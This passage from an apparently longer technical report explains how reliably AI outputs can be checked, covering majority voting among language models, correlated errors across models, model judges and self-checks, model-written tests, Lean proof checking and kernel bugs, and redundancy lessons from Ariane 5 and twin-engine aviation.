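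Self-consistent errors are also hard to detect. Tan and colleagues measured how often different detection methods rated a wrong answer as more suspicious than a right one. Guessing would succeed half the time. A method based on how much the answers differ in meaning succeeded 82–92% of the time on errors that varied, but only 36–54% of the time on self-consistent ones. Asking the model whether its answer was true worked somewhat better on self-consistent errors, succeeding 53–75% of the time. A self-check can therefore catch some errors that further attempts would only repeat.

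### A million steps without an error

If nearly all errors are random slips, voting at every step can prevent a very long chain of steps from failing. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this with the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. The player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg for temporary storage and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks this takes 1,048,575 moves. Leading models that tried to write out the whole solution had usually failed with more than five or six disks.

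The researchers' system, MAKER, calls a model separately for each move. The model was GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model that doesn't reason at length before answering. Each prompt contains a strategy for solving the puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replies with the next move and the resulting position, and the system passes both to the next call, so no call has to process the long history of earlier moves.

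The number of votes per move is not fixed. MAKER keeps asking until one reply is three votes ahead of every other, so it spends extra calls only on moves where the replies disagree. If each reply is right with probability *p*, and all wrong replies are the same, the right one reaches a lead of *k* votes first with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)ᵏ).

For example, if one reply in 1,000 is wrong and errors are independent, requiring a lead of two votes would solve the whole puzzle 35% of the time, and requiring a lead of three would raise that to 99.9%.

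Dividing the task into single moves also keeps the cost down. If each call made many moves, the sequences would rarely match, so voting would take much longer. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time would cost about 23,000 times as much with 1,000 moves per call as with one, according to Meyerson and colleagues' cost formula.

Some errors were not independent. MAKER therefore discards replies that are longer than 750 tokens (pieces of words) or don't follow the required format, and asks again. About 10% of replies longer than roughly 700 tokens were wrong, versus about 0.1% of shorter ones. Meyerson and colleagues also counted the moves on which the first two replies were both wrong. If errors were independent, no more than one or two such moves would have been expected. There were many more when the system accepted long replies and repaired faulty formats, and discarding those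 replies eliminated some of these shared errors. One move still took 18 rounds of voting, for no apparent reason, but MAKER made every move correctly.

The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The same known procedure works at every step, so the model only has to carry it out. The researchers knew the right answers, so they could measure the model's error rate on a sample of moves in advance. Ordinary code can check whether two moves are the same. In a task such as writing a report, two good answers may look different, and people may not know the right steps beforehand.

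*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) calculates that a million-step task needs both the votes and the transfer of information between steps to fail no more than about once in a million steps. If one transfer in 100,000 lost something essential, the chance of finishing the puzzle would be about 0.003%, even with perfect votes. MAKER avoids such losses by passing on the puzzle's complete position, which has a short description. Most projects have no equally short and complete description of everything the next step might need.

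A few lines of code can also solve the puzzle. The result shows that a model can carry out a known procedure very reliably, but it doesn't show that voting can find the procedure. Meyerson and colleagues describe promising early experiments in which models also vote on how to divide up a task, but they have applied this mainly to multiplying large numbers.

### Votes among different models

A different model may not repeat the first model's errors. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. This definition of a shared error is strict, because it excludes questions on which the second model makes the same error only some of the time.

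Measured overlap is much higher under looser definitions. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared answers to multiple-choice questions from 349 models in one collection and 71 in another. On some tests, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models choosing at random among the three wrong options of a four-option question would match a third of the time. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, so the models an operator would most like to combine may also make the most similar errors.

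*LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined the answers of 37 models to more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 were wrong on 160 questions, or about 1.3%. They all chose the same wrong option on one of these questions, and 36 of them did on six others. A vote would return those wrong answers, and the agreement among the models would make them look very reliable. A few such cases could also be mistakes in the answer key.

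In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, language models' errors remained correlated with those of another kind of automated grader when the researchers switched to each company's higher-tier models. Shared training data is one possible cause. The graders may also have interpreted the instructions more literally than the human raters did, or the raters may have followed unwritten conventions. The researchers could not separate these explanations with their data.

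### Nine judges, about two votes

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) measured how these shared errors affect a panel of models. Nine models from seven companies, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, read 1,000 pairs of sentences and decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. The answer that most of 100 people had chosen counted as correct.

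The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine votes worth about 2.2 independent ones. All nine models were wrong on 51 pairs of sentences, although fewer than one such case would be expected if their errors were independent. The panel got 72.0% right, while independent judges with the same strengths and weaknesses were predicted to get about 94%.

The best single judge, Qwen3-32B, scored 71.8%, almost as much as the panel. On three other sets of questions, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 percentage points. But an operator needs questions with known answers to find out which judge is best. A judge chosen at random would score 67.5% on average on the first set, 4.5 points less than the panel.

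Adding judges or changing how their votes were combined made little difference. Five judges were equivalent to 1.96 independent votes on average, and adding the other four raised that by only 0.22. Giving more weight to accurate judges raised the panel's score from 72.0% to 72.2%. When Kohli asked the judges to reason step by step, their errors became more alike and the panel's accuracy fell to 69.2%. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which come from different companies, so choosing one model per company doesn't ensure independence.

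Part of the overlap may come from the task. The sentence pairs were often ambiguous, and the models chose "contradiction" more readily than people did, which accounts for about half of the wrong answers on the 51 pairs. These errors seem to reflect a shared interpretation of "contradiction" as much as a failure to reason. But the nine judges were worth only 2.7 votes even on the pairs that people found clear, and 2.0 on a separate test with definite right answers.

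Because the agents' votes are correlated, even an unlimited panel would make some errors. A formula in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) puts the remaining error at 11.7% if each agent is wrong 20% of the time and the correlation between the agents' underlying tendencies to err is 0.5. Changing the number of votes required for a decision can trade one kind of error for another but cannot eliminate the remaining error.

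### The limit on choosing among answers

Models can be combined by majority vote, in a cascade, or with a *router*, which picks one model for each question. All of these methods choose among the models' answers, and Josef Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that no such method can be right on a question that every model gets wrong. Accuracy therefore cannot exceed 1 minus the *co-failure rate*, the share of questions on which all the models are wrong. This limit doesn't apply to a system that combines several drafts into a new answer.

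The correlation between pairs of models does not reveal this limit. Suppose three models each get 20 of 100 yes-or-no questions wrong, and any two of them are both wrong on exactly 10. Their errors could overlap in either of these ways:

| Number of models wrong | Questions, first case | Questions, second case |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60 | 70 |
| One | 30 | 0 |
| Two | 0 | 30 |
| Three | 10 | 0 |

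Every pairwise correlation is 0.375 in both cases. In the first, no method of choosing among the models' answers can get more than 90 questions right, and a majority vote gets all 90. In the second, at least one model is right on each question, so a perfect chooser would get all 100. But a majority vote gets only 70, fewer than any single model, so a high limit doesn't guarantee that voting will work.

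Chen measured the limit with up to 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The number varies because not every model had answered every set of questions.

| Questions | Models | All models wrong | Best single model | Highest possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 67 | 17 of 330 | 83.6% | 94.8% |
| Programming contests | 18 | 5 of 63 | 82.5% | 92.1% |
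| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 84.6% | 100% |

In mathematics, the models were all wrong on 5.2% of the problems. A standard statistical model based on the pairwise correlations predicted only 2.1%. Its predictions were accurate for two language models but became less accurate as more were added. The 5.2% figure is based on 17 shared failures, so the true rate is uncertain, and Chen gives a range of 3.0% to 8.1%.

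In graduate science, the limit did not restrict the models, but this was mostly due to the multiple-choice format. If 52 models guessed at random among four options, the chance of all being wrong would be about one in three million. When Chen repeated 79 of the science questions without the options, all the models were wrong on the same ten (12.7%), and the best model's accuracy fell from 91% to 77%. A correct guess raises the theoretical limit, but a real system has no way to recognise it.

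Chen concludes that shared failures limit the gains in mathematics, while in science the problem is choosing the right answer. Choosing seems to be the larger problem in mathematics too, since a perfect chooser could improve on the best model by 11.2 percentage points. The co-failure rate may also include grading errors. If an automatic grader doesn't recognise the correct answer to a problem, it marks every model wrong on it. The best model scored only 83.6%, which is surprisingly low for a 2026 model on these problems, and an earlier version of the grader had misjudged one model's accuracy by 26 points.

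Choosing the right model for each question was very difficult. On a mixture of easier tests, the best of 15 models got 92.3% right, and choosing perfectly among them would have reached 96.7%. The best of four routers, programs that pick a model for each question, captured only about 9% of the possible gain on the questions reserved for testing it, which could easily be due to chance. Another router, GPT-5-mini with a description of each model's strengths, sent every question to the same model. When the good models disagree, it is apparently hard to tell from a question's wording which one will be right.

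### Mixed models or one model repeated

A vote among models of unequal quality can be less accurate than the best model alone. Chen tried all 455 possible groups of three from 15 models. On average, the majority was less accurate than the group's best member by 10 percentage points on hard questions and 2 points on easier ones, because two weaker models could outvote a stronger one.

The result was different when Chen chose six models of similar accuracy and compared equal numbers of answers. Three answers from different models beat three answers from the best single model by 2.7 points on average, and the mixed group won in all 60 splits of the data. The correlation between errors was 0.42 for the mixed group and 0.80 for the repeated model, so three votes were equivalent to about 1.6 independent votes for the mixed group and 1.2 for the repeated model. On mathematics problems the advantage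 was 2.0 points, which could be due to chance.

This agrees with the programming experiment by Nogueira and colleagues, where mixed models captured more of the possible gain from voting but the best single model was still more reliable. Mixing helps if the alternative is to repeat one of several equally good models, but if one model is clearly better, adding the others' votes can remove its advantage. These comparisons use equal numbers of answers, not equal prices, so a much cheaper model could still be worth repeating.

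### Disagreement as an alarm

A vote has to produce an answer even when it is close. An operator can instead treat disagreement as an alarm, as the A310's flap controls do, and send the question to a person. A single dissenting model is then enough to trigger a review, so an error can be caught even when most of the models make it.

*Dealing with Hallucinations* describes a test in which models sorted customer messages by topic, such as refunds or changes to an order. The table shows the share of messages the models disagreed on, and the errors that would remain if people resolved those cases correctly.

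| Models | Messages sent to a person | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 14.1% |
| 2 | 12.6% | 3.7% |
| 3 | 18.5% | 2.2% |
| 5 | 28.1% | 0.7% |

With two models, people would review about an eighth of the messages and remove almost three quarters of the errors. The task was favourable because it offered many topics, so two models that were both wrong often chose different ones. The results come from one dataset and exclude a model that performed badly.

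The alarm also worked in Kohli's experiment, but a person would have to review a much larger share of the cases. The nine judges agreed unanimously on 319 of the 1,000 sentence pairs and were right on 90.9% of them. When at least one judge disagreed, the majority was right only 63.1% of the time. Sending every disagreement to a person would catch about 251 of the panel's 280 errors, but it would mean reviewing 68% of the pairs. The alarm would catch 22 of the 51 cases in which all nine judges were wrong, because they had not all given the same wrong answer. It would miss the other 29, in which they had.

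How well the alarm works depends on how the shared errors arise. *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* (2026) describes nine voters who usually err independently but sometimes enter a state of shared failure that changes each one's chance of being wrong. Suppose each voter is wrong 10% of the time normally and 90% of the time in the shared state, which occurs on 5% of yes-or-no questions. If people review every question without a unanimous vote, they have to review 61% of the questions, yet 5% of the unanimous answers are wrong, almost the same as the 5.1% error rate of a simple majority vote. The voters are unanimous as often in the shared state as they normally are, so unanimity doesn't indicate which state they are in.

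The alarm can also send a question to a stronger model instead of a person. Chen had the cheap model GPT-5-nano answer each question five times and used the agreement among its answers to decide which questions to pass to Claude Opus 4.8. On questions not used to set the threshold, this method was 11.4 percentage points more accurate than passing randomly chosen questions to Opus at the same cost. When Chen added noise to the agreement score until it hardly distinguished right answers from wrong ones, almost all of the advantage disappeared.

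## Comparisons with deterministic checks

People trust deterministic checks, such as test suites and proof checkers, more than votes or model judges. They have three reasons for this, and one can apply to a check even when the others don't.

### Repeatable, sound and independent

A check is *repeatable* if it always gives the same verdict on the same answer. It is *sound* if it never accepts a wrong answer (*a* = 0). Its errors may also be *independent* of the generator's.

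| Check | Repeatable | Sound | Errors independent of the generator's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model judge with its randomness turned off | Yes | No | Often not |
| Tests written by the generator | Yes | No | Often not |
| Tests written by someone else | Yes | No | More nearly |
| Proof checker | Yes | Yes, for the statement it receives, unless the checker has a bug | Very nearly |

Repeatability alone does little for reliability. If a deterministic test suite accepts 760 correct programs and 60 incorrect ones, a second run accepts the same 820, so the likelihood ratio of the second run is exactly 1.

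Soundness matters much more, because every answer a sound check accepts is right, however bad the generator is. If only one attempt in 100 succeeds, the system needs about 100 attempts per answer but never delivers a wrong one. Iyengar reports that, given thousands of attempts at each of 128 competition maths problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct produced at least one right answer to 98% of them, but its most common answer was right on only about 43%. A sound check that also accepted every right answer would have let the system solve 98%.

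Independence matters only when a check is not sound, because a sound check rejects every wrong answer, however the error arose.

### The same generator with two different checks

*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) compares different checks on the same generator, OpenAI's GPT-4, which attempted 100 problems of each of four kinds. In the Game of 24, the player uses arithmetic to combine four numbers into 24. In graph colouring, the points of a network must be coloured so that no two linked points share a colour. Blocksworld asks for a plan to rearrange stacked blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same puzzle with the actions and objects given disguised names.

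After each attempt, either GPT-4 or a short, sound program judged the answer. If the answer was judged wrong, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The table gives the share of problems solved.

| Problem | One attempt | GPT-4 checks itself | Sound check, says only "wrong" | Sound check, names the first error | Sound check, 15 fresh attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 38% | 28% |
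| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 37% | 40% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 87% | 68% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 8% | 9% |

With the sound check, GPT-4 ran out of attempts on every problem it still failed, so the system never accepted a wrong answer.

The self-check failed mainly by rejecting right answers, not by approving the model's own errors, the failure sceptics usually describe. In graph colouring it rejected 113 of 118 right answers and accepted only 25 of 382 wrong ones. This gives a likelihood ratio of 0.65, so an accepted colouring was less likely to be right than an unchecked one. In Mystery Blocksworld it rejected 100 of 103 right plans. The loop then replaced those right answers with later, usually worse ones.

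In the Game of 24, the self-check accepted 79% of right answers and 10% of wrong ones. That ratio of 7.6 is respectable, but if only 5% of all answers are right, only 29% of the accepted ones would be right. The actual result was worse. The acceptance rates came from a set that included easier puzzles, and in the loop GPT-4's mistaken criticisms also went into its next prompt.

Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the improvement came from having many guesses and a sound check, not from the feedback. The results for three of the four problem types fit that conclusion. In Blocksworld, however, the model solved 87% of the problems when it was told the first error, compared with 68% when it made fresh attempts, so the content of the feedback seems to have helped there.

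GPT-4 is now very old, and newer models are much better at checking this type of problem. Stav and colleagues found that revision removed about two thirds of errors on logical satisfiability problems. But a few lines of code already check such answers perfectly, so a better self-check can at most match that accuracy.

### Retrying against imperfect tests

Most software has no check that accepts only correct programs, just tests that run the program on some inputs. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) studies what happens when a model keeps writing programs until one passes such tests.

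Suppose a model attempts 100 programming tasks. On 80 of them, each attempt has an 80% chance of being right. The model can't solve the other 20 and writes a different wrong program each time. The tests accept every right program and 10% of wrong ones, and the system delivers the first program that passes. In the last column, a right program earns one point and a wrong one loses four.

| Attempts allowed | Right programs delivered | Wrong programs delivered | Share right | Net value |
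|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.0 | 3.6 | 94.7% | 49.6 |
| 2 | 75.5 | 5.7 | 93.0% | 52.8 |
| 3 | 77.6 | 7.4 | 91.3% | 48.2 |
| 5 | 78.0 | 10.1 | 88.5% | 37.5 |
| 10 | 78.0 | 15.0 | 83.9% | 18.1 |
| Unlimited | 78.0 | 22.0 | 78.0% | −9.8 |

The model solves the easier tasks within a few attempts. After that, nearly every new program that passes is a wrong answer to a task the model cannot solve. Two attempts are best here, even if attempts cost nothing.

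Stroebl and colleagues found the same pattern with real programs. They generated 200 programs for each task in HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, and used a much larger collection of tests to check which of the programs that passed the original tests were correct. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models shown. With a high enough penalty, it was best not to try at all. Several weak models could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, however often they retried, because too many of the programs that passed the original tests were wrong.

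In one exercise, the task was to return the positive numbers in a list. A wrong solution turned decimals into whole numbers, and it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers. Rerunning those tests would not have exposed the fault, but adding one decimal would have. Tests can also reject correct programs, as *Large Language Monkeys* (2024) notes.

Iyengar later measured the false-accept rate of the HumanEval tests, the share of wrong programs that pass, for 17 models. It rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. As Stroebl and colleagues found, passing programs from stronger models can still be right more often, because those models write fewer wrong programs.

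Developers can adjust a check that gives a score for a stronger generator by changing the threshold for passing. For 16 of 19 scoring models that Iyengar examined, wrong maths answers from a larger Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from a smaller one. The difference disappeared when the threshold was reset for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed. A test suite has no such threshold, so developers have to write more tests as the generator improves.

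### Checking each line of algebra

A sound check of a whole answer is rarely available, but many answers contain small claims that code can check. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) check equations while a language model is still working through a maths problem. Their program picks out the equations the model writes and calculates both sides, trying several values for any variables. If the sides differ, the program stops the model, deletes everything after the faulty line, and adds a note that begins with "Wait" and gives the two conflicting values. The model has to find the correction itself. Each check takes about 25 milliseconds on an ordinary processor.

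Three open models attempted 2,700 problems in symbolic mathematics, five times each.

| Model | Right without checks | Right with checks | Answers interrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 62.4% | 68.0% | 53.1% |
| Gemma-4-12B | 45.2% | 48.2% | 41.5% |
| Qwen3-4B | 23.4% | 24.8% | 21.8% |

The models wrote only 6–7% more text. Accuracy rose by 6 to 10 percentage points among the answers with a failed check and hardly changed among the others. For Qwen3-30B, about 82% of the gain came from problems it had solved in one to three of four attempts without checks, so the checks mostly corrected random slips on problems the model could already solve.

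The check misses many errors and can raise false alarms. It examines each equation separately, without reference to the problem, so it cannot detect that the model misread the question, chose a strategy that could not work or calculated correctly from a false premise. Depending on the model, it found a faulty equation in 22–72% of the wrong answers from unchecked runs. It can also flag an equation that is true only under the problem's assumptions. For Qwen3-30B, the published figures imply that roughly half or more of the answers the check would have flagged were right in the end, either because the alarm was false or because the model later corrected the mistake.

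Elimelech and colleagues compared their method only with uninterrupted reasoning. Since Tsui found that the single word "Wait" can make a model recheck its work, some of the gain may come from the interruption rather than the evidence. Interrupting the model equally often, but at random, would separate the two effects.

### Tests written by the model that wrote the code

Coding agents often write their own tests. Once written, these tests are as repeatable as any others, but a misunderstanding that caused a fault in the program can also lead the agent to write a test that passes only if the fault is present.

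*On the risk of coding before testing* (Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis, 2026) compared tests that language models wrote before any code existed with tests they wrote after faulty code. Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, each wrote ten programs for every task in three collections. The researchers discarded the correct programs, those that crashed, and those that failed more than half of the reference tests, then kept the faulty program that was hardest to catch for each task. Tests written before the code detected 25% of the faults, while tests written after it detected 14%. Asking the models to reason step by step did not remove the difference.

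In the report's terms, *a* was 75% for tests written first and 86% for tests written afterwards. Even if the tests accepted every right program, the likelihood ratio would be at most 1.33 and 1.16 respectively. The selection of hard faults makes both figures worse than they would be for ordinary faulty programs. The difference between them is more informative, and developers can avoid the extra missed faults by writing the tests first. But even the tests written from the task alone missed most of the faults. The model may have misread the task both times, as separate programmers sometimes do, or left out the input that exposes the fault.

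The usual measures of a test suite may not reveal the problem. Coverage, for example, is the share of the code that the tests run, but a test can run a faulty line and still require the wrong result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) reports that coverage can be a moderately good guide to how many bugs the tests detect when models write them from correct code, but that the correlation is weak when models write them from faulty code.

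### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Proof checkers avoid the problem of untried inputs because a proof covers every case. Lean, a language for writing mathematics that a computer can check, has a small core program called the *kernel* that examines each step. The kernel guarantees that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement matches what the author meant.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives the small example of a formal version of Fermat's Last Theorem which states that *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ never equals *c*ⁿ for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false. Someone would probably notice this mistake, since nobody could prove the statement.

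A statement that is too easy to prove is more dangerous. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Karazoupis (2026) deliberately wrote one for Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. The formal version requires only that the sum of the two primes minus the target number equals 0. Lean's subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 6 − 20 is 0, and the primes 3 and 3 satisfy the statement for every even target from 6 upwards. Six different proof checkers accepted the proof. Their agreement was no evidence that the statement matched the conjecture, because all six received the same wrong statement.

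That example was a trap, so it shows that this can happen but not how often. Xena describes a real collection, the hundreds of mathematics papers that OpenAI released in October 2026. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, about 38 had code that did not state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had not claimed that the code always did, but a reader who saw that a paper "comes with Lean code" could easily have assumed so.

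Reading the statement can also be a lot of work. A formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest theorems in mathematics, depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions that determine the theorem's meaning. If a definition is wrong, the kernel will correctly check a different theorem.

A correct formal theorem does not guarantee that the written proof accompanying it is correct. *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation* (Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, 2026) shows that the Lean proof of OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, does not correspond to the written one. An AI that has to produce code the kernel accepts can change the argument, which may repair or bypass an error in the original. The paper also proves that no algorithm can resolve the ambiguities of mathematical prose in general. This result concerns the worst case,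 so it does not show that translations of ordinary theorems usually go wrong.

The same gap exists outside mathematics. Zhang (2026), in *Reliable Agentic Data Systems*, considers a user who asks how many accounts were reachable from a certain account "during March". The database returns the first 100 rows and reports a total of 343. A simple program can reject the claim that there were 100 accounts and confirm 343. But it cannot determine whether "during March" refers to when the contacts happened or when someone recorded them, so somebody has to ask the user.

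### When the proof checker has a bug

The kernel is a program, so it can contain faults. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an open problem about sequences of whole numbers. Lean's kernel accepted the proof, although it was invalid. *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026) explains that the kernel had failed to check one part of an unusual kind of definition.

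A separately written checker, nanoda, also accepted the proof. It inspected the part that the kernel had missed, but it had an unrelated bug, and the version in use was a week out of date. The proof passed both checkers because the expression that the kernel never examined was one that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. A check's average error rate describes the inputs on which it was measured, so a low rate offers little protection against an adversary who searches for inputs that defeat the check and submits only those.

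The second checker was still worth having, because getting a false proof past both required two bugs instead of one, and nanoda caught all the further kernel bugs that an OpenAI model specialised in security later found. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026) describes four additional kernels that Lean's developers have since added, and a command that runs a proof through all of them. One of these kernels, con-leche, has a proof that it can never accept a contradiction, provided that standard set theory is consistent, and the official kernel checked that proof. A translation of con-leche into Rust guards against bugs in Lean's compiler, which the Rust compiler is unlikely to share.

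This is N-version programming again, in favourable conditions. Any disagreement between kernels is a reason to stop, and stopping is safe. The versions are small and check precisely defined rules, and developers can repair a fault once it appears.

### What a machine-checked disproof guarantees

On December 4, 2026, OpenAI released an internal model's disproof of the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. The conjecture is that every smooth four-dimensional space with the same topology as a sphere can also be matched to it by a map that is smooth in both directions. A single counterexample refutes it. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) explains that Lean accepted a proof that one exists, and that the proof uses only Lean's standard axioms and leaves no step unproved.

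*GCY's audit of the claimed smooth 4D Poincaré disproof* (Go Check Yourself, 2026) reports that the Lean code runs to 327,902 lines in 1,931 files. The final theorem takes only a few lines, and its terms come from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which human experts check. To know what Lean has proved, a mathematician needs to read those few lines and the Mathlib definitions behind them. For example, the formal conjecture does not require the space to be compact, but this does not let in irrelevant non-compact counterexamples, because no non-compact four-dimensional manifold has the basic shape, or homotopy type, of the sphere.

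Go Check Yourself lists the definitions inside the proof as still needing inspection. Inspecting them would help establish what the intermediate results mean and how they relate to the papers, but the final theorem does not depend on this inspection. If the kernel works correctly, a badly chosen definition can make the proof fail but cannot make a false final statement pass.

People still have to read the rest of the release, which consists of six papers. The main paper distinguishes the new spaces from the ordinary sphere using Khovanov homology, a tool from the study of knots. The Lean proof uses a different method, based on counting solutions called monopoles. In *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!*, Morrison (2026), who helped develop the theory behind the Khovanov method, points out that the argument using it has no Lean proof yet and invites others to help write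 one. The papers also argue that there are infinitely many such spaces and calculate a geometric quantity for one of them, but the theorem that Lean checked doesn't cover those results.

### When no deterministic check exists

No deterministic check can decide whether a legal memo is persuasive or whether a summary leaves out something important, so developers must either use a fallible judge or leave these qualities unchecked.

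The arguments against using a model judge are that it rejects correct work and can create false confidence. In data that Iyengar analysed, a coding agent fixed 32.5% of real software issues in one attempt. When a model judge filtered its work, the share fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected almost a quarter of the correct fixes and the agent had no second attempt. A judge can also hide its own false accepts, as happened in the cascade with an estimated error rate near 3%. Stechly and colleagues warn that failures of self-checking could do serious harm where reliability matters most.

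The argument for a judge is that without one, wrong fixes reach the user. With only one attempt, a judge can't raise the share of issues solved, because it can only withhold fixes, and that measure doesn't count the wrong fixes it stops. If it stopped half of them, it would block about 34 wrong fixes and 7.4 right ones per 100 issues. That is worthwhile if a wrong fix does more than 22% as much harm as a right one does good, which is probably true for a security patch but may not be for a draft that a programmer will read anyway.

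The choice of filter also depends on the number of attempts. Iyengar's planning method, which uses a small sample with known answers, chose no filter for one attempt, a lenient one for two and a stricter one for four or more. The best judge also varied with the task. Choosing among several answers by their combined score from judges and scoring models got 86–93% of MATH-500 problems right, compared with about 81% for ordinary model judges. On the science questions of GPQA, the same method got only about 43%, less than a single call to a judge. A developer who can label a few dozen cases can therefore test which check suits the task rather than rely on a general rule.

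For many tasks, a program can check only part of the work. It cannot judge a financial report, but it can check the sums, confirm that the cited documents exist and compare each figure with its source. Stechly and colleagues expect most practical systems to rely on a collection of such partial checks. Zhang adds that the system should tell the user which claims have passed a check and which have not. A system could avoid making unsupported claims by marking everything "unverified", so Zhang also counts how often it can support what it tells the user.

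## Working systems, human double checks and teams of AI agents

In most of the experiments described so far, the components worked separately. Programmers never saw each other's code, and models voted without reading each other's answers. In a working system, components often share software, weather or maintenance staff, and the people or AI agents who check something often know that others are checking it too. Both can change how often the components or checkers fail together.

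### A backup with the same software

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. It carried two units with identical hardware and software to measure its orientation and movement, one active and the other running alongside as a backup. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the main computer could not switch to the backup when the active unit failed, because the backup had failed one data cycle (72 milliseconds) earlier.

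Both units had tried to store a number in a format that cannot hold anything above 32,767. The number depended on the rocket's horizontal speed. The software came from Ariane 4, which picks up horizontal speed more slowly, so the number had never grown too large there. The calculation was useful only before lift-off, but it kept running for about 40 seconds of flight because this had once made it easier to restart an interrupted Ariane 4 countdown.

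The engineers had looked for this kind of error. They found seven variables that might grow too large and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected because they believed physical limits or a wide safety margin would keep their values small enough.

Each unit detected the error and shut itself down, as its specification required. This makes sense for a random hardware fault, because the other unit will probably still work. But a software fault in one unit is also in its copy, and the Board concluded that the design had switched off two healthy units. The main computer then treated the active unit's last output, which was diagnostic data, as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go. The Board suggested that the units could have kept sending their best estimates. ESA's *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations* includes a rule that no sensor may stop sending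 these estimates.

Several layers of human checking had also missed the fault. Each level of testing was supposed to cover what the previous level could not. The tests of the units left out Ariane 5's flight path because the specification did not include it. The simulations of the complete system included the flight path but replaced the real units with software models. The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board criticised the assumption that separate tests, or earlier flights on Ariane 4, had already shown that the units would work. It said the review process contributed to the failure, but noted that reviews in a programme of this size deal successfully with thousands of problems.

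### Two engines over an ocean

Airliners with two engines have a much better record. American rules used to keep them within 60 minutes' flying time of a suitable airport, in case one engine failed. Regulators began to grant exceptions in 1977 and extended the limit to 120 minutes in 1985 and 180 minutes in 1988. The FAA's *Extended Operations (ETOPS) of Multi-Engine Airplanes* (2007) reports that the number of these longer flights grew from fewer than 1,000 a month in 1985 to more than 1,000 a day in 2004. Over the same period, the rate of engine shutdowns in flight fell to less than half its 1980s level.

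The permitted distance depends on that rate. To fly up to 180 minutes from an airport, a combination of aircraft and engine could have no more than 0.02 shutdowns per 1,000 engine-hours, or one per 50,000. At that rate, one of two engines would shut down about once in 2,500 ten-hour flights. If failures are independent, the other would fail in about one in 17,000 three-hour diversions. An aircraft would therefore lose both engines at most about once in 40 million flights. Aircraft with a higher shutdown rate, about 0.05 per 1,000 engine-hours, could fly only up to 120 minutes from an airport.

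Regulators do not rely on this multiplication alone. They can also count failures and look for the causes, because it is obvious when an engine stops in flight. Before approval, an airframe-engine combination normally needed 250,000 engine-hours of service, and then the faults that had caused shutdowns had to be corrected. After approval, the FAA monitors the shutdown rate worldwide and can withdraw its approval.

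Airlines also have to reduce the risk that one maintenance mistake disables every engine. Downer (2009) explains in *When Failure is an Option* that different people must do the same maintenance job on each engine of an aircraft that flies these routes. On a three-engine Lockheed L-1011, the same mechanics had refitted the oil lines on all three engines without the seals that prevent leaks, so all three engines failed.

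The Seattle Times' *Boeing's 777 Will Be Tops When It Comes To Etops* (1993), which presents Boeing's side, counts 15 engine shutdowns far from an airport in more than 312,000 flights by the twin-engine Boeing 767. All 15 aircraft diverted. But 15 cases are weak evidence on whether engines fail independently. If the remaining engine failed after one shutdown in ten, there would still be a 21% chance of no second failure in 15 cases. The thousands of flights a month that followed are much stronger evidence.

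The article also states that no twin-engine airliner had ever had an accident because one engine shut down and the other then failed. Yet in 1989 a British Midland Boeing 737 crashed near Kegworth in England after one engine failed and the pilots shut down the healthy one by mistake. The engines had no mechanical fault in common, but the same crew controlled both, and the failure of one led the crew to turn off the other.

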